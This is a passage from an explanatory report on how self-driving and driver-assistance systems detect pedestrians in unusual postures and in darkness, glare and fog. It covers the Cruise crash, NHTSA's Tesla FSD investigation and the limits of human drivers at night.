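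| Network | Normal scenes | Rain and fog | Accident scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | 82.2 | 67.5 | 3.4 |
| DeepLabV3+ | 83.7 | 71.9 | 2.1 |

Some of the accident scenes also contained rain or fog, but bad weather alone lowered the networks' scores by only 12 to 15 points, so it cannot explain a drop of about 80. Three detectors that draw boxes around objects did no better. Their precision for people in the accident scenes was between 0.2 and 0.3 on a standard scale from 0 to 100.

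The researchers then flipped and rotated the training images to include people at unusual angles. Precision rose to 21.7 for one detector, Faster R-CNN, but only to 7.2 and 6.1 for the other two. A rotated picture of a standing person is not a realistic picture of someone lying down, because the limbs and clothing hang differently and the street rotates along with the person.

These results describe an extreme case, because the training set was small and contained no one lying down. A company with a large fleet will have collected at least some images of people in that posture, so its networks should do better.

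More ordinary variation seems to do much less harm. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares detection rates between groups of pedestrians who differ in leg and elbow position, body orientation or hidden joints, such as people facing the camera and people seen from the side. With the threshold set to zero, the best detector, Cascade R-CNN, showed differences below one percentage point except where something hid part of the lower body. This result is favourable because a threshold of zero keeps every candidate box, which would cause constant false alarms in traffic.

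To check whether small figures caused the differences, the same study repeated the comparison using only pedestrians more than 110 pixels tall. The differences all stayed in the same direction, and their average sizes changed by less than 1.5 points. Posture therefore has an effect separate from figure size, although a small one in this range. Further training reduced the differences for legs, elbows and hidden joints in one smaller detector, a version of YOLOv12.

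The two studies suggest that networks cope with variation covered by their training examples but can fail almost completely outside it. A hidden lower body is an exception to this pattern, because it is common in traffic. Neither study reports results for wheelchair users or people in costumes, so the figures can't be assumed to apply to these groups.

### Children and skin tone

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the most extensive comparison of demographic groups. The researchers ran eight existing pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from four collections. Two annotators independently labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult, and as male or female, based on appearance. For skin tone, the researchers used the 3,513 existing labels in one American collection, because the European collections contained very few people with dark skin.

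On average, the detectors' miss rate was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. It differed by 1.19 points between men and women, and by 0.44 between people with light and dark skin. The first public version of the preprint gave a much larger difference for skin tone, 7.52%, which many news reports repeated. The revised result no longer supports the claim that these detectors generally miss people with dark skin more often. But it comes from a single collection that mixes day and night, so it could hide a difference that appears only in some conditions.

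Earlier studies were narrower. Li and colleagues note that Wilson and colleagues tested two general object detectors for a skin-tone difference, using one collection of images. Kogure and colleagues examined age, but with a small dataset and a detection method that is now outdated.

The simulation study *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) suggests that the age difference comes from size, although children may also be rarer in the training data, and their proportions and movements differ from those of adults. Detectors in the study also performed poorly on small bodies, while gender and skin tone made little difference. The disadvantage for small bodies disappeared when pedestrians were near the car. If the shape of a child's body were the main problem, the disadvantage should have remained at close range.

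This would mean detectors find children later than adults rather than not at all, which can still be dangerous. Suppose a detector needs a figure to be 50 pixels tall. With the simulated camera described above, it would find the adult at 25 metres and the child at 16. A car at 30 mph covers the difference in 0.7 seconds. Since the car needs about 13 metres to stop, it would have 12 metres to spare for the adult and less than 3 for the child.

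Li and colleagues considered only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible, so their figures leave out the hardest cases. But the test was harder than real driving in one way, because the detectors had only one camera image at a time, whereas a robotaxi combines data from several sensors over many frames. The percentages therefore don't measure the share of children that a robotaxi would miss.

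### The Cruise crash of October 2023

A crash in San Francisco shows what can happen when someone is in an unusual posture and an unusual place at once. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi without passengers was crossing an intersection beside a Nissan with a human driver. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes and published a redacted version of the analysis in a filing with California regulators (Cruise, 2024). Exponent depended on data from Cruise, and the redactions remove much of the detail about the software, but the account is still unusually full.

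A pedestrian had entered the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. Up to this point, the robotaxi's software detected, classified and tracked her correctly. It also predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. But it checked predicted paths only for conflicts with its own route, and did not account for what would happen if the other two collided.

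The Nissan hit the pedestrian at about 22 mph, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. She tumbled over its bonnet and roof and landed face down in the robotaxi's lane, 0.78 seconds before the second impact. Within a second of the first impact, the software began to classify and track her only intermittently. It last labelled her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi reached her. A simpler signal, that something occupied the space ahead, finally triggered the brakes, but so late that the car slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph before it hit her.

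Exponent calculates that, to avoid hitting her, the software would have had to command braking no later than 0.78 seconds before impact, the moment when she landed in the lane. It concludes that the collision may not have been avoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses the same figure to argue that physics did not rule out stopping in time. Both are right, but stopping in time would have required the software to respond with no delay.

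Koopman's criticism of the earlier seconds is stronger. The robotaxi accelerated by 8 mph while the pedestrian was walking across its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. It then had several warnings: a person standing in a traffic lane, a car driving into her, and that car braking hard. A slower approach would have left more room whatever happened next.

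### Why the car moved on

Cruise's software based its response to a collision on where the impact was and how severe it seemed. To find the location, it used the object's tracked position just before contact. At that moment, the robotaxi's own body hid all of the pedestrian from the lidar sensors except one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The resulting track placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, so the software recorded a side impact.

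After a frontal collision with a person, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. After a side impact, it was supposed to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position as a place to stop. The car halted 1.78 seconds after the impact, then moved off again about a twentieth of a second later and dragged the woman roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

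Her feet and lower legs were visible to the left side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. The wheels provided evidence too. The left front wheel had run over her and set off the anti-lock brakes, and it later spun because her body was holding the car back. The software eventually treated the mismatch in the wheels' rotation as a vehicle fault and stopped the car. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

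Exponent found that the inaccurate position affected the car's response, but the loss of the label "pedestrian" did not, because after a collision the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a vulnerable person. A human driver who had just seen someone fall in front of the car would assume that she was still there, even if they could not see her over the bonnet. Cruise's software made no such assumption. Koopman describes it as having in effect forgotten her, and argues that after such an impact the car should not have moved without permission from the company's remote staff. The staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over by then.

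Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 units of the software and says that the fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. NHTSA quotes this description in the closing summary of its investigation into Cruise vehicles and pedestrians. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles when the crash happened. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance would be about 39% at the higher rate and about 5% at the lower rate. The crash fits the higher rate better, but a single crash is too little evidence to establish which rate is closer.

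Cruise said that with its software update the car would have remained stationary after the impact. The recall describes the remedy as a change to the collision detection subsystem, which determines how the car responds after a crash. The recall mentions no change that would help the car keep track of a person who falls in front of it.

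## What do darkness, glare and fog do to the sensors and the software?

In Tempe, lidar measured Herzberg's position for more than three seconds before she became visible on the forward camera's recording. What a self-driving car can detect in the dark depends heavily on its sensors, and also on how many dark scenes its software was trained on.

### Cameras and the shortage of light

A camera pixel in effect counts photons, the individual packets of light, during each exposure. Photons arrive at random, so the count varies even when the scene doesn't change. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of

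N / √N = √N.

A pixel that collects 10,000 photons has a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, and one that collects 100 photons has a ratio of 10. The sensor's electronics add noise too, which matters most in low light.

To find a pedestrian, the software needs the person to look different from the background. Suppose that at night each pixel showing a dark coat collects 80 photons and each pixel showing the road behind it collects 100. The difference is 20, but it varies randomly by √(80 + 100), or about 13, so it barely stands out. With 100 times as much light, the difference is 2,000 and the random variation is only about 134.

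A network can partly compensate for noise by combining pixels. Averaging 100 pixels of a pedestrian's coat and 100 of the road reduces the noise by a factor of ten, so a large, nearby figure remains detectable in light too dim to reveal a distant one. Distance matters more when the car's headlights are the only light. In daylight, doubling the distance to a pedestrian leaves a quarter as many pixels on the figure, which halves the figure's overall signal-to-noise ratio. Under headlights alone, each of those pixels also collects a quarter as many photons, so the ratio falls to a quarter of its original value.

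A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves across the image. If the car is turning at 20 degrees per second, the image from the previous section's simulated camera slides sideways at about 250 pixels per second. An exposure of a thirtieth of a second smears a pedestrian by 8 pixels, more than half the width of an adult 25 metres away. Cutting the exposure to a quarter reduces the smear to 2 pixels but halves the signal-to-noise ratio.

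### Headlights and low sun

Oncoming headlights and a low sun cause a different problem by making one part of the image far brighter than the rest. A sensor's dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and dimmest light it can record in one image. If a pixel can hold 10,000 electrons and its electronics add noise of about 2 electrons, the ratio is 5,000 to 1. The sun can be a million times brighter than a shaded road. An exposure short enough for the sky may leave a pedestrian in the shade almost black, while one long enough to show the pedestrian turns the area around the sun completely white.

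Cameras made for cars combine several exposures of different lengths, and manufacturers advertise ratios of a million to one between the brightest and darkest light they can record. But the exposures happen at slightly different moments, so moving objects may not line up. A better sensor also doesn't remove the light that scatters inside the lens or off a dirty windscreen. Suppose scattered light adds 1,000 photons to every pixel in the night example. The coat now gives 1,080 and the road 1,100. The difference is still 20, but its random variation has grown from 13 to 47, which is enough to hide the coat.

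### Lidar and dark clothing

Lidar supplies its own light, so it doesn't need daylight. Sunlight is actually a source of noise for it, and it tends to work slightly better at night. Its range depends on how much of each laser pulse comes back. If a person fills the beam, all of the pulse hits them, their clothing scatters a fraction ρ of it in all directions, and the share that reaches the sensor falls with the square of the distance R:

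returned power ∝ ρ / R².

A lidar needs some minimum power to register a return, so its maximum range is proportional to the square root of the surface's reflectance. A lidar that detects a surface of 10% reflectance at 200 metres would detect one of 2.5% at only 100 metres. A car at 45 mph takes five seconds to cover 100 metres, so this loss is tolerable in a city. At 70 mph the car covers that distance in 3.2 seconds, and braking at 7 metres per second squared uses about 70 of the 100 metres, before allowing for any delay.

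Clothing that looks black isn't always dark to a lidar. Most automotive lidars use near-infrared light, and many black dyes reflect it well, although carbon-based pigments do not. The number of returns can also limit detection. With beams 0.1 degrees apart, about 30 hit an adult at 100 metres and 7 or 8 at 200 metres. Seven or eight may be enough to detect an object but too few to identify it as a person.

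### Radar, thermal cameras and fog

Radar works in complete darkness, isn't affected by glare, and directly measures how fast an object is approaching. But a human body reflects radio waves much more weakly than a car's metal panels do, perhaps a hundredth as strongly. The waves spread out on the way to the object and again on the way back, so the returned power falls with the fourth power of distance. If an object reflects a hundredth as much, the radar's detection range for it is therefore about a third as long (the fourth root of 100 is about 3.2). A radar that detects a car at 200 metres would detect such a weakly reflecting pedestrian at about 63 metres.

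Conventional radars also measure direction coarsely. A two-degree error puts an object 1.7 metres out of place at 50 metres, enough to confuse someone on the kerb with someone in the lane. Radar also can't use speed to tell a person standing in the road from the signposts and manhole covers around them, because they all approach the car at the same speed. Developers of older driver-assistance systems often made the software ignore radar returns from stationary objects to avoid phantom braking, so it also ignored some real obstacles.

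Thermal cameras detect the infrared radiation that warm objects emit, so neither darkness nor dark clothing hides a person from them. But a person shows up only if they are warmer or cooler than the background. Clothing at 30°C emits about 31% more radiation than a road at 10°C, so the person stands out. Against a road at 32°C, the same clothing emits about 3% less than the road, and the person almost disappears. Thermal cameras also produce coarser images than ordinary cameras, cannot show the colour of a traffic light, and must be mounted outside the windscreen because ordinary glass blocks the radiation they use.

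Fog affects these sensors very unequally. For an ordinary camera in daylight, the contrast between an object and its background falls with distance d as

C = C₀ × e^(−βd),

where C₀ is the contrast close up and β measures how thick the fog is. If contrast falls to 5% at 100 metres, β is about 0.03 per metre, and 30% of the contrast remains at 40 metres. A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, so only about 9% of its usual return survives at that distance. The droplets also send some of the light straight back, which can produce false returns. Radar copes much better, because car radars use waves about 4 millimetres long and fog droplets measure around a hundredth of a millimetre.

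### Too little information or too little training?

A detector can fail at night because the signal contains too little information, or because the network trained on too few night scenes. If a pedestrian's pixels are indistinguishable from noise, no training will recover them, and the car needs more light, another sensor or a lower speed. If the information is there but the network hasn't learned to use it, more night images should help. Pedestrians look different in headlights than in daylight. The light comes from the front and low down, often reaches the legs before the head, and leaves the background black. Night is therefore a covariate shift, in Schmidt and colleagues' terms, for a network trained on daytime images.

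Retraining a network on night images helps to distinguish errors caused by unfamiliar conditions from errors caused by information missing from the image. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) made this possible with *ACDC*, a collection of street images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Networks trained on clear daytime streets lost much of their accuracy on these images, most of all at night. Training on labelled images from the difficult conditions recovered a large part of the loss, but night remained the hardest of the four. The images must have contained the information needed for the accuracy that training recovered. The remaining gap could reflect either lost information or too little training data. The annotators had a daytime photograph of each place, but still marked some night-time regions as too unclear to label with certainty.

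Adding a sensor can give the software information it otherwise lacks. KAIST, a Korean university, published a collection of street scenes that pairs every colour image with a thermal one. Zhou, Chen and Cao (2020) trained a detector on these pairs, and its miss rate was about 8% both by day and at night. This is encouraging, but the standard version of the test leaves out small and heavily hidden pedestrians, and the training and test scenes come from the same city.

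### Does darkness widen the gaps between groups?

Li and colleagues, whose overall comparison appears in the previous section, initially reported that the gap for people with dark skin grew significantly in images with low brightness and low contrast. In the revised version of their preprint, they instead reported a significant difference between men and women at night. Since the overall gap for skin tone nearly vanished in the revision, the earlier low-light result is weak evidence until someone reproduces it with more images.

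Clothing may matter more than skin because it takes up more of the image. At 25 metres, a face in the simulated camera's image is about 6 pixels high on a figure 50 pixels high, and clothing covers most of the rest. A comparison of skin tones at night that doesn't account for clothing could easily measure the effect of clothing instead.

A child's small size should matter more in the dark. A child 1.1 metres tall covers about 40% as many pixels as an adult at the same distance, so the signal-to-noise ratio of the whole figure is about 37% lower. Daylight usually provides enough signal that this does not matter, but near the limit of what a camera can detect, the difference could cause the car to miss the child. This is an inference from the physics, and a fair test would compare children and adults at the same distances under the same headlights.

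### Automatic braking in the dark

Track tests of automatic emergency braking (AEB) complement detector benchmarks by showing whether a car stops. They cover cars with human drivers, most of which rely on cameras and radar, so they are weak evidence of how a robotaxi with lidar would perform. In 2019 the American Automobile Association tested four saloon cars and found their pedestrian systems ineffective at night.

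The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, found the same weakness in crash records. The institute's Jessica Cicchino reported in 2022 that pedestrian AEB was associated with about 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but she found no evidence of a benefit on dark roads without street lighting. She compared cars with and without the system, so other differences between the cars or their drivers could affect the result. However, it is hard to see why they would cancel the benefit only on unlit roads.

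IIHS then introduced a night test in which a car approaches an adult dummy that is crossing the road or walking along it, once with low beams and once with high beams. Of the first 23 models it rated in 2022, only four earned the top rating, and more than half received the lowest passing grade or no credit. Most of the same models had done well by day. The following year, IIHS made a good night result a condition of its highest award, which gave manufacturers a strong reason to improve, so the 2022 figures shouldn't be applied to current models. A car that brakes well for a standard dummy may not do so for one in different clothing, since IIHS later found that some cars braked less effectively when the dummy wore reflective strips.

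In 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which will require new light vehicles in the US to brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians, including pedestrians in the dark. Cars must avoid hitting an adult dummy in tests at up to about 40 mph. They must pass several of the pedestrian tests in near-total darkness (at most 0.2 lux of ambient light), with low beams and again with high beams. The test with a child running out from behind parked cars takes place only in daylight. Other tests check that the car doesn't brake for a steel plate in the road or a gap between parked cars, which limits how far a manufacturer can lower the threshold for braking.

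The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association of carmakers, sued in January 2025 to overturn the standard. The rule sets a compliance date of September 2029, and Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, which covers events of March 2026, still gives 2029 as the starting year. Even if it takes effect unchanged, the standard requires tests in darkness but not in glare or fog. Its daylight tests exclude driving towards a low sun, and no test takes place when fog, smoke or dust affects visibility.

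### When the software doesn't notice

Poor vision is less dangerous if the car responds to it. For example, a car that can see only 40 metres ahead can drive slowly enough to stop within that distance. To do this, it needs degradation detection, which is software meant to identify when the sensors can no longer see well enough. Without it, the car treats detecting nothing in thick fog the same as detecting nothing on a clear day.

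Suppose there is an obstacle in the lane ahead in one of every 1,000 situations. The detector misses 1% of such obstacles in clear conditions and 60% in glare. If it reports nothing, the probability of an obstacle is then about 1 in 100,000 in clear conditions but about 1 in 1,700 in glare. A 1 in 1,700 chance may not justify braking hard, but it can justify slowing down, which has much smaller drawbacks. But software that doesn't detect the glare will keep using the probability for clear conditions, which is about 60 times too low.

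A second sensor may add little if the software doesn't detect that the first has become less accurate. Suppose a camera estimates the distance to a car ahead with a typical error of 1 metre, and a radar with an error of 3 metres. The best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its squared error, so the camera gets 90% of the weight and the combined error is 0.95 metres. If glare raises the camera's error to 10 metres and the software detects this, it shifts most of the weight to the radar, and the combined error is 2.9 metres. If the software doesn't detect the change, it keeps the camera's weight at 90%, and the combined error is 9 metres.

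Software can easily measure some kinds of image degradation, for example by counting fully white pixels or checking how sharply lane markings appear at a known distance. Thin fog and dust are harder to measure because they lower contrast gradually, and they can make an occupied road look empty. A radar return where the camera shows nothing would be a useful warning, but a car with only cameras has no such independent check. Having several forward cameras doesn't provide one, since a low sun can dazzle all of them at once.

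The right response depends on the product. A robotaxi has to slow down or stop by itself, and Zoox's recall over heavy smoke, described in the first section, shows that this can fail too. Driver assistance can hand over to the driver if it warns them early enough. At 65 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 104 metres to stop, a distance the car covers in 3.6 seconds at its original speed, so a warning one second before impact is almost useless for avoiding the crash.

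### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system, and it relies only on cameras. In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation covering an estimated 2,410,002 Teslas, after it identified four crashes in which a car with FSD engaged had entered an area of reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) gives sun glare, fog and airborne dust as examples of what reduced the visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian and another involved a reported injury.

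Johna Story, aged 71, died in Arizona in late November 2023. Bloomberg reported that she had stopped on Interstate 17 to help at the scene of an earlier crash when a Tesla Model Y struck her in low sun. She was therefore hard to see and in a place where training images rarely show pedestrians. The public evidence doesn't show how much each factor contributed. Chen (2026), in *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Fatal Pedestrian Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*, reports that in June 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over the crash, so the court in that case will not make a finding on the cause.

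Tesla introduced degradation detection when it began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, under an order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automation. The next day, it began developing an update to the degradation detection. The timing suggests that the update was connected with the crash, but NHTSA gives only the dates.

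### Nine crashes and one update

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. The investigation grew to cover an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, with model years up to 2026. By then the agency had counted nine crashes, with one person killed and one injured. It also listed six more recent incidents that might be related.

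The main finding of NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) is that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver to the deterioration, "until immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, where FSD either failed to detect the degraded state or gave the driver too little time to react. In each of these crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, even though vehicles are familiar objects.

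Tesla told NHTSA that its update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. Jalopnik treats this as a failing grade. The figure is the manufacturer's own estimate, made after the event, and "may have affected" is weaker than "would have prevented". Tesla had every reason to make the estimate as favourable as the evidence allowed, yet it did not claim that the update might have helped in the other six crashes. NHTSA's concern covers both the original system and the updated version. In March 2026 the agency did not know when the update had gone out or which cars had it.

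Nine is probably an undercount. Tesla said limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. The investigation does not measure how FSD performs on an ordinary dark road. In a footnote to its later questions, the agency defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear, and notes that headlights may clear darkness and wipers may clear rain.

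### Would radar have helped?

Jalopnik argues that radar or lidar would have detected what the cameras missed, since fog, dust and glare have little effect on either. That is mostly true of radar, but lidar loses much of its return in fog. Jalopnik also quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as saying that radar had "reduced SNR" (the signal-to-noise ratio) and that humans drive with eyes. His first claim could be true if the software combines the sensors badly, and false radar returns can certainly cause phantom braking. But if the software weights the sensors correctly, an independent sensor should not make the combined estimate worse, and it helps most when the camera is dazzled.

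Tesla is trying to deal with glare by getting more information from its cameras. On an earnings call in April 2025, it announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation from glare. The term seems to mean that the network uses the sensor's raw values, before they are processed into an image for human eyes. This could help, because that processing discards small differences in very bright and very dark areas. But using raw values cannot recover detail from a pixel that has already reached its maximum value, or remove the noise that scattered light adds.

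### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked for the maximum distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise reduced visibility, to alert the driver and to disengage, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all. Investigators could compare those times with the time a driver needs to respond.

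In one question, the agency asks for all material related to a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but the public file doesn't show what is in the document or whether the title is meant seriously.

Other questions concern the trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms. NHTSA asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. It also requests figures on this trade-off for two versions of the degradation detection, including each version's threshold and number of training examples with fog, glare or dust. These questions imply that the degradation detection is a trained classifier. If so, it can fail in unfamiliar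 conditions just as a pedestrian detector can, and a higher threshold will reduce false warnings but cause it to miss some real degradation.

A 2024 update also changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who has stopped watching the road may not notice the quieter alert, though it annoys drivers less when it is wrong. NHTSA asks what testing supported the change and whether Tesla's public statements encourage such inattention. Its examples include a Tesla post claiming that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Musk's claim that it can operate in all conditions.

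The public is unlikely to see most of the answers. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold marked parts of its reply to the agency's first questions, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024). Tesla later claimed confidentiality for another entire reply, so no public version exists, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Outsiders therefore know Tesla's analysis of the nine crashes mainly through the agency's short summaries and cannot check the estimate of three.

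Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the July questions. A week before the deadline, it asked for six more weeks to answer eight of them, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September. They include the questions on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the details of each crash, the driver alerts and false braking. An engineering analysis can end with or without a recall, and this one was still open when NHTSA granted the extension.

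## How do human drivers fail at night, and how does that differ?

Drivers in the United States killed 7,080 pedestrians in 2024. According to NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026), 76% of the deaths occurred in the dark and 20% in daylight. The share in the dark varies with the type of road and the pedestrian's age. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026) puts it at 83% on interstate highways and 55% on local streets. It was 88% for people aged 25 to 34, and about half for children under 16 and people aged 75 or over. Between 2010 and 2020, pedestrian deaths in darkness rose by 63% and other pedestrian deaths by 21%, according to the National Academies' *Improving Pedestrian Safety at Night* (2025).

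These figures don't show how much of the danger comes from poor visibility. Fewer people walk at night, so the risk per mile walked must be even higher than the share of deaths suggests, but Jackson and colleagues note that there are no good national data on miles walked. Tired and drunk drivers are also more common at night. To isolate the effect of darkness, researchers have tested sober, alert drivers in simulators and on closed roads.

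### Why drivers don't slow down

Leibowitz, Owens and Post (1982) argued in *Nighttime Driving and Visual Degradation* that night driving is dangerous partly because drivers can usually stay in their lane without trouble, even on an unlit road. Steering and recognising hazards depend on different visual functions, and darkness badly impairs only the second. People can steer as well at night as by day, but they become much worse at recognising and responding to infrequent hazards, a pattern the researchers called selective degradation.

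Drivers steer by large features such as lane edges, which they can follow even with blurred or peripheral vision. To recognise a person they need fine detail, but the centre of the retina, which supplies that detail, works poorly in dim light.

Drivers can constantly see that they are steering well, because the car stays between the lines. But they rarely find out about a pedestrian they failed to notice unless they hit or nearly hit one. Leibowitz (1984), in *Traffic Safety*, concluded that drivers take confidence from their steering, don't realise how poorly they recognise hazards, and typically drive too fast at night. Alcohol widens the gap between confidence and ability. He proposed a public education campaign and a return to lower speed limits at night.

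Owens and Tyrrell (1999), in *Effects of luminance, blur, and age on nighttime visual guidance*, tested the theory in a driving simulator. Narrowing the drivers' field of view made their steering less accurate but did not reduce their visual acuity, the ability to make out fine detail. Extreme blur and low light reduced acuity but did not make steering less accurate. This is good evidence that steering and acuity are separate abilities.

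Older drivers were an exception to this pattern, steering progressively worse as the light fell, which may help explain why many are reluctant to drive at night. The results also concern performance rather than confidence, so they give less support to the claim that drivers overrate themselves.

### Contrast, glare and age

A pedestrian is visible only if they look lighter or darker than the background. One can express this contrast as

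C = |L₁ − L₀| / L₀,

where L₁ is the brightness of the pedestrian and L₀ that of the road behind. If a coat has a brightness of 0.8 units and the road 1.0, the contrast is 20%. Oncoming headlights scatter light inside the eye, which lays a bright veil over the whole scene. A veil of 1.0 units raises the coat to 1.8 and the road to 2.0, so the contrast falls to 10%. Eyes need more contrast in dim light than in daylight, so this can be enough to make the person disappear. Older eyes scatter more light and let less of it through to the retina.

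Leibowitz and colleagues explain that many people also become short-sighted in dim light, because the eye's focus drifts back to an intermediate resting position. Special glasses for night driving can correct this.

In *Limitations in Drivers' Ability to Recognize Pedestrians at Night*, Wood, Tyrrell and Carberry (2005) measured how headlight beam, clothing, glare and driver age combine to affect recognition. Ten younger and ten older people drove around a closed circuit and responded when they first recognised a pedestrian. With low beams, black clothing and glare, they recognised only 5% of the pedestrians. Even without glare, the older drivers' mean recognition distance for black clothing on low beams was 0.0 metres, which must mean that they almost never recognised the pedestrian before reaching them. Younger drivers with high beams recognised pedestrians in reflective markings at a mean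 of 220 metres. Twenty drivers are too few for precise percentages, but chance is very unlikely to explain a range from 0 to 220 metres.

### Can a driver on low beams stop in time?

Black, Brough and colleagues (2023), in *Making night-time pedestrians safer using innovative clothing designs*, tested 14 drivers aged 19 to 28 with normal vision. Each drove a Toyota Camry on low beams around a one-kilometre circuit without street lighting and tapped a pad when they recognised a pedestrian at the roadside. On average, they recognised a pedestrian dressed in black from about 35 metres away.

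Suppose a driver at 40 mph (17.9 metres per second) takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The car needs

17.9 × 1.5 + 17.9² / (2 × 7) = 26.8 + 22.9 ≈ 50 metres

to stop. If the driver recognises the pedestrian at 35 metres, only 8 metres remain when the brakes take effect, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 32 mph. To stop within 35 metres, it would have to be going no faster than about 31 mph. At 55 mph, the car covers 37 metres during the reaction time alone, so it hits the pedestrian at full speed.

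The 35 metres already allows for the time drivers took to tap the pad, so adding 1.5 seconds counts part of the reaction twice. With a reaction time of one second, the car needs 41 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 20 mph. The pedestrians also stood on the far side of the road, where low beams throw less light, so drivers might recognise someone on the near side sooner.

The result is also too favourable because the drivers were young and alert and faced no oncoming traffic. The 35 metres is only an average, with a standard deviation of about 24 metres, so the drivers must have recognised some pedestrians from much closer.

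### Expectation, alcohol and lost attention

Drivers on ordinary roads don't know that a pedestrian is about to appear. Black and colleagues tried to make their test less predictable by moving or removing a pedestrian in four of the 14 laps, but the drivers still knew what to look for. If surprise halved the recognition distance to 17.5 metres, a car at 40 mph would reach the pedestrian before the driver began to brake.

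Many pedestrians die in places where drivers may not expect them. NHTSA reports that 73% of pedestrian deaths in 2024 occurred away from intersections. Jackson and colleagues count 1,162 deaths on interstates, freeways and expressways, where the victims include stranded motorists, construction workers and tow-truck drivers. Surprise may have contributed to these deaths, but speeds are also higher on such roads, and the statistics can't separate the two effects.

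Alcohol explains only some fatal pedestrian crashes. NHTSA estimates that in 15% of those in 2024, the driver had a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08 grams per decilitre, the legal limit in most states. In 81%, the driver had no alcohol in their blood. The pedestrian had reached the 0.08 level in 27%.

Distraction is harder to measure, because no blood test can detect it. Jackson and colleagues think the official rates are almost certainly too low, especially for drivers. Reported distraction has increased in recent years, perhaps partly because reporting has become more thorough. Like a driver in the dark, a driver talking on the phone can often stay in the lane while missing other events, and so may not notice that they are driving worse.

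Fatigue slows reactions and can make a driver fall asleep for a moment. In two seconds of sleep at 40 mph, the car travels 36 metres, slightly more than the mean distance at which the young drivers recognised a pedestrian in black.

### Reflective strips on the joints

People can recognise someone walking from just a few points of light moving with the joints, a cue researchers call biological motion. Pedestrians can use this by wearing reflective strips around their wrists, elbows, knees and ankles. In headlights, dark clothing between the strips may be invisible, but the strips still move in the pattern of a walk.

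Black and colleagues compared such strips with other clothing. The table gives the mean distance in metres at which drivers recognised pedestrians who were walking on the spot.

| Clothing | Facing the car | Side-on to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Black top and trousers | 32 | 36 |
| Fluorescent yellow top | 54 | 54 |
| Sports clothing with some reflective parts | 83 | 66 |
| Joint strips, 0.75 cm wide | 134 | 137 |
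| Joint strips, 1.5 cm wide | 143 | 149 |

The distance averaged about 135 metres across all the strip designs. That gives a driver at 40 mph about 7.5 seconds before reaching the pedestrian, compared with 2 seconds when the pedestrian wears black. Fluorescent yellow helped much less, because it needs ultraviolet light from the sun to glow.

The position of the strips mattered more than the amount of reflective material. Seen from the front, the sports clothing had about 45 square centimetres of reflective material and the narrow strips had about 39, yet drivers recognised the pedestrian wearing strips from 50 metres further away. Drivers could tell which way the pedestrian was facing from about 118 metres with the strips, compared with about 26 metres with black clothing.

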